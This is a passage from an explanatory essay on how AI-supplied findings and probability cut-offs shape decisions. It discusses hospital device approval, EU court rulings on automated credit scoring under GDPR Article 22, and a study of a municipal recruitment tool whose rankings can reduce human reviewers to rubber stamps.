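The judge in the earlier example, who required a 90% probability of guilt, was applying this rule with k = 9.

The table applies three cut-offs to a simplified set of 100 devices. The AI judges 20 of them to be 95% likely to be safe, 20 to be 80% likely, and 20 each to be 60%, 40% and 10% likely. Its probabilities are exactly right, so 19 of the first 20 are safe, 16 of the second 20 are safe, and so on.

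| Cut-off | How bad a wrong "yes" is, compared with a wrong "no" | Devices called safe | Unsafe devices among them | Safe devices called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equally bad | 60 | 13 | 10 |
| 75% | 3 times as bad | 40 | 5 | 22 |
| 90% | 9 times as bad | 20 | 1 | 38 |

The AI has not misjudged anything in any row, and no fact about the devices makes one row correct. The row the hospital should want depends on how it weighs the harm from an unsafe device against the loss of a good one.

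The cut-off can also decide a verdict. Suppose device G's ratings of 80 for benefit and 60 for cost contribute 52 points, and the AI gives it an 80% probability of being safe. With a cut-off of 75%, the AI outputs "yes", and G gets the full 30 points for safety and passes with 82. With a cut-off of 90%, the AI outputs "no", and G fails with 52. The board's weight of 0.3 sets how many points a "yes" adds, but not the probability needed for a "yes". Whoever sets the cut-off therefore also has a hidden influence on how much safety counts.

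This choice is a trade-off between two kinds of harm, so it belongs to the board under Christiano's own principle that people should make the trade-offs. Douglas's argument weakens that principle less than it weakens the belief that people have made every trade-off once they have set the weights.

### Asking for probabilities instead

One reply is that the AI should report its uncertainty and leave the cut-off to the people who decide. Critics gave a similar reply in the 1950s to philosophers who had argued that scientists must make value judgments to accept a hypothesis. In the hospital, the AI would report "80% likely to be safe". The board could then give G 80% of the 30 safety points, for a score of 76, or apply its own cut-off. Some AI judges already return a probability for each answer.

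Douglas raises two objections. First, scientists often can't say in practice how uncertain their early choices have made the final result. Studies of causes of death often rely on death certificates, which are known to be unreliable for some rare cancers, but nobody knows exactly how often they are wrong. Second, a probability is itself a finding, so someone has to decide whether the estimate of 80% is good enough to report, and that again depends on the consequences of error. In her view, the reply moves the value judgment back a step and makes it harder to see.

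In the hospital's case, getting probabilities instead of yes-or-no findings greatly reduces the supplier's influence, although the influence that remains can still flip a close verdict. If reasonable choices in reading the evidence could put G's probability anywhere from 75% to 85%, G's score would range from 74.5 to 77.5, a difference of 3 points. With a yes-or-no finding, the supplier's choice of cut-off moves the score by 30 points. Probabilities help only if the AI's 80% claims are right about 80% of the time. And as the example of the prosecutor and the judge showed, a supplier that chooses which tests to run can steer a decision even when its probabilities are accurate.

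Douglas also considers letting someone other than the scientists make the value judgments. These overseers would have to follow the research at every stage and have the authority to change it. She thinks the scientists would resent this and think less about the consequences of their research. A hospital using an AI has an easier option, because its board can write down a cut-off for each criterion in advance. The board can't foresee every judgment, such as whether a patient who dropped out of a trial counts as a failure, but it can ask the AI to list the ones that could change the verdict.

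### When the law treats a score as the decision

European judges have had to rule on who makes a decision when one company supplies a score and another acts on it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

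SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had said that banks refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's step counted as the decision, because the agency wouldn't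 have to give the applicant an explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender couldn't give one without knowing how the score was calculated.

The lender had formal authority in this case, but the Court looked at what determined the outcome in practice, which is close to Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority. The ruling doesn't settle who decides when people set the weights, because SCHUFA controlled both the facts and the weights. Suppose a bank set its own weights for income, debts and past payments, and an AI supplied the findings. The bank could say that its priorities shaped every score. A rejected applicant could reply that nobody at the bank had looked at the findings and that a formula had determined the result. The law also protects only people, so it wouldn't apply when a hospital chooses between devices.

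In February 2025 the Court went further in case C-203/22, which concerned the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the agency had actually used her data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the agency could tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is very close to disclosing the flip points of her score.

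In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new text would list the conditions under which companies may make fully automated decisions, and would allow such decisions for contracts even if a human could have made them. The proposal kept the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so courts would still have to ask whether the supplier of a score has made the decision.

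### Choosing from a list that the AI has already cut

In hiring, people may still choose, but only among the candidates an AI has shown them. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, analysed a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The municipality and the tool's maker together write a template that sets the questions and how much each score counts, so the people hiring have a say in the weights.

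The municipality had not yet introduced the tool, so the study compares three possible ways of using it and has no results from real hiring. The researchers analyzed documents and more than ten hours of interviews with staff and the tool's maker. One of the researchers co-owns the firm that carried out the assessment for the municipality. The last column of the table gives the researchers' judgment of whether the manager who makes the final choice could take responsibility for it, given the process that led to it.

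| Use of the tool | Candidates that no person assesses | Can the manager take responsibility? |
|---|---|---|
| It only collects applications and checks basic requirements | Those who miss a basic requirement | Yes |
| Its scores replace the recruiters' own first scores, and staff meet to discuss its ranking | Those who miss a basic requirement | In principle, but only partly in practice |
| Its ranking decides who gets an interview | Everyone below the cut-off as well | Not for the rejected candidates, and at best partly for the others |

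The tool is the same in all three rows. In the second, staff can overrule the ranking, but they no longer come to the meeting with their own opinions. Accepting the ranking takes no effort, while changing it means going through each candidate's scores. In the third, staff make a real choice among the shortlisted candidates but can't reconsider anyone else. Suppose the true suitability of 100 candidates is normally distributed and the tool's scores correlate with it at 0.8, which would be very good. The best candidate would still miss a shortlist of ten about one time in seven, and no later interview could correct that.

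The findings also narrowed the choice in Denver, but the bullets they eliminated would have lost under any positive weights. A candidate who comes eleventh, though, may be better than the tenth on several questions and have lost only because of the weights or one wrong score.

The municipality's existing process also had weak accountability. Staff didn't record why they had chosen one candidate over another, so a personnel manager couldn't later find out how they had reached a decision. The researchers judged that a manager could partly trace decisions if the tool's scores replaced the recruiters' first round.

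They also found that the tool sent a minority of candidates to human scorers, who took earlier answers into account, while the AI scored each answer separately. The human and AI marks looked the same, so a recruiter couldn't tell when two equal scores came from different methods. After the assessment, the maker had to disclose which candidates people had scored, and the municipality began to record its informal decisions.

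A person who has the last word may control very little. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, an essay that draws on earlier research, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue that a human in the process can become a rubber stamp, particularly when there are many cases or little time. They ask whether that person has the time, information, incentives and attention to contest what the AI produces. Brännström and colleagues add that the person also needs the authority to act on what they know. For example, a hiring manager might read every score, find one plainly wrong and still be unable to invite a candidate from below the cut-off.
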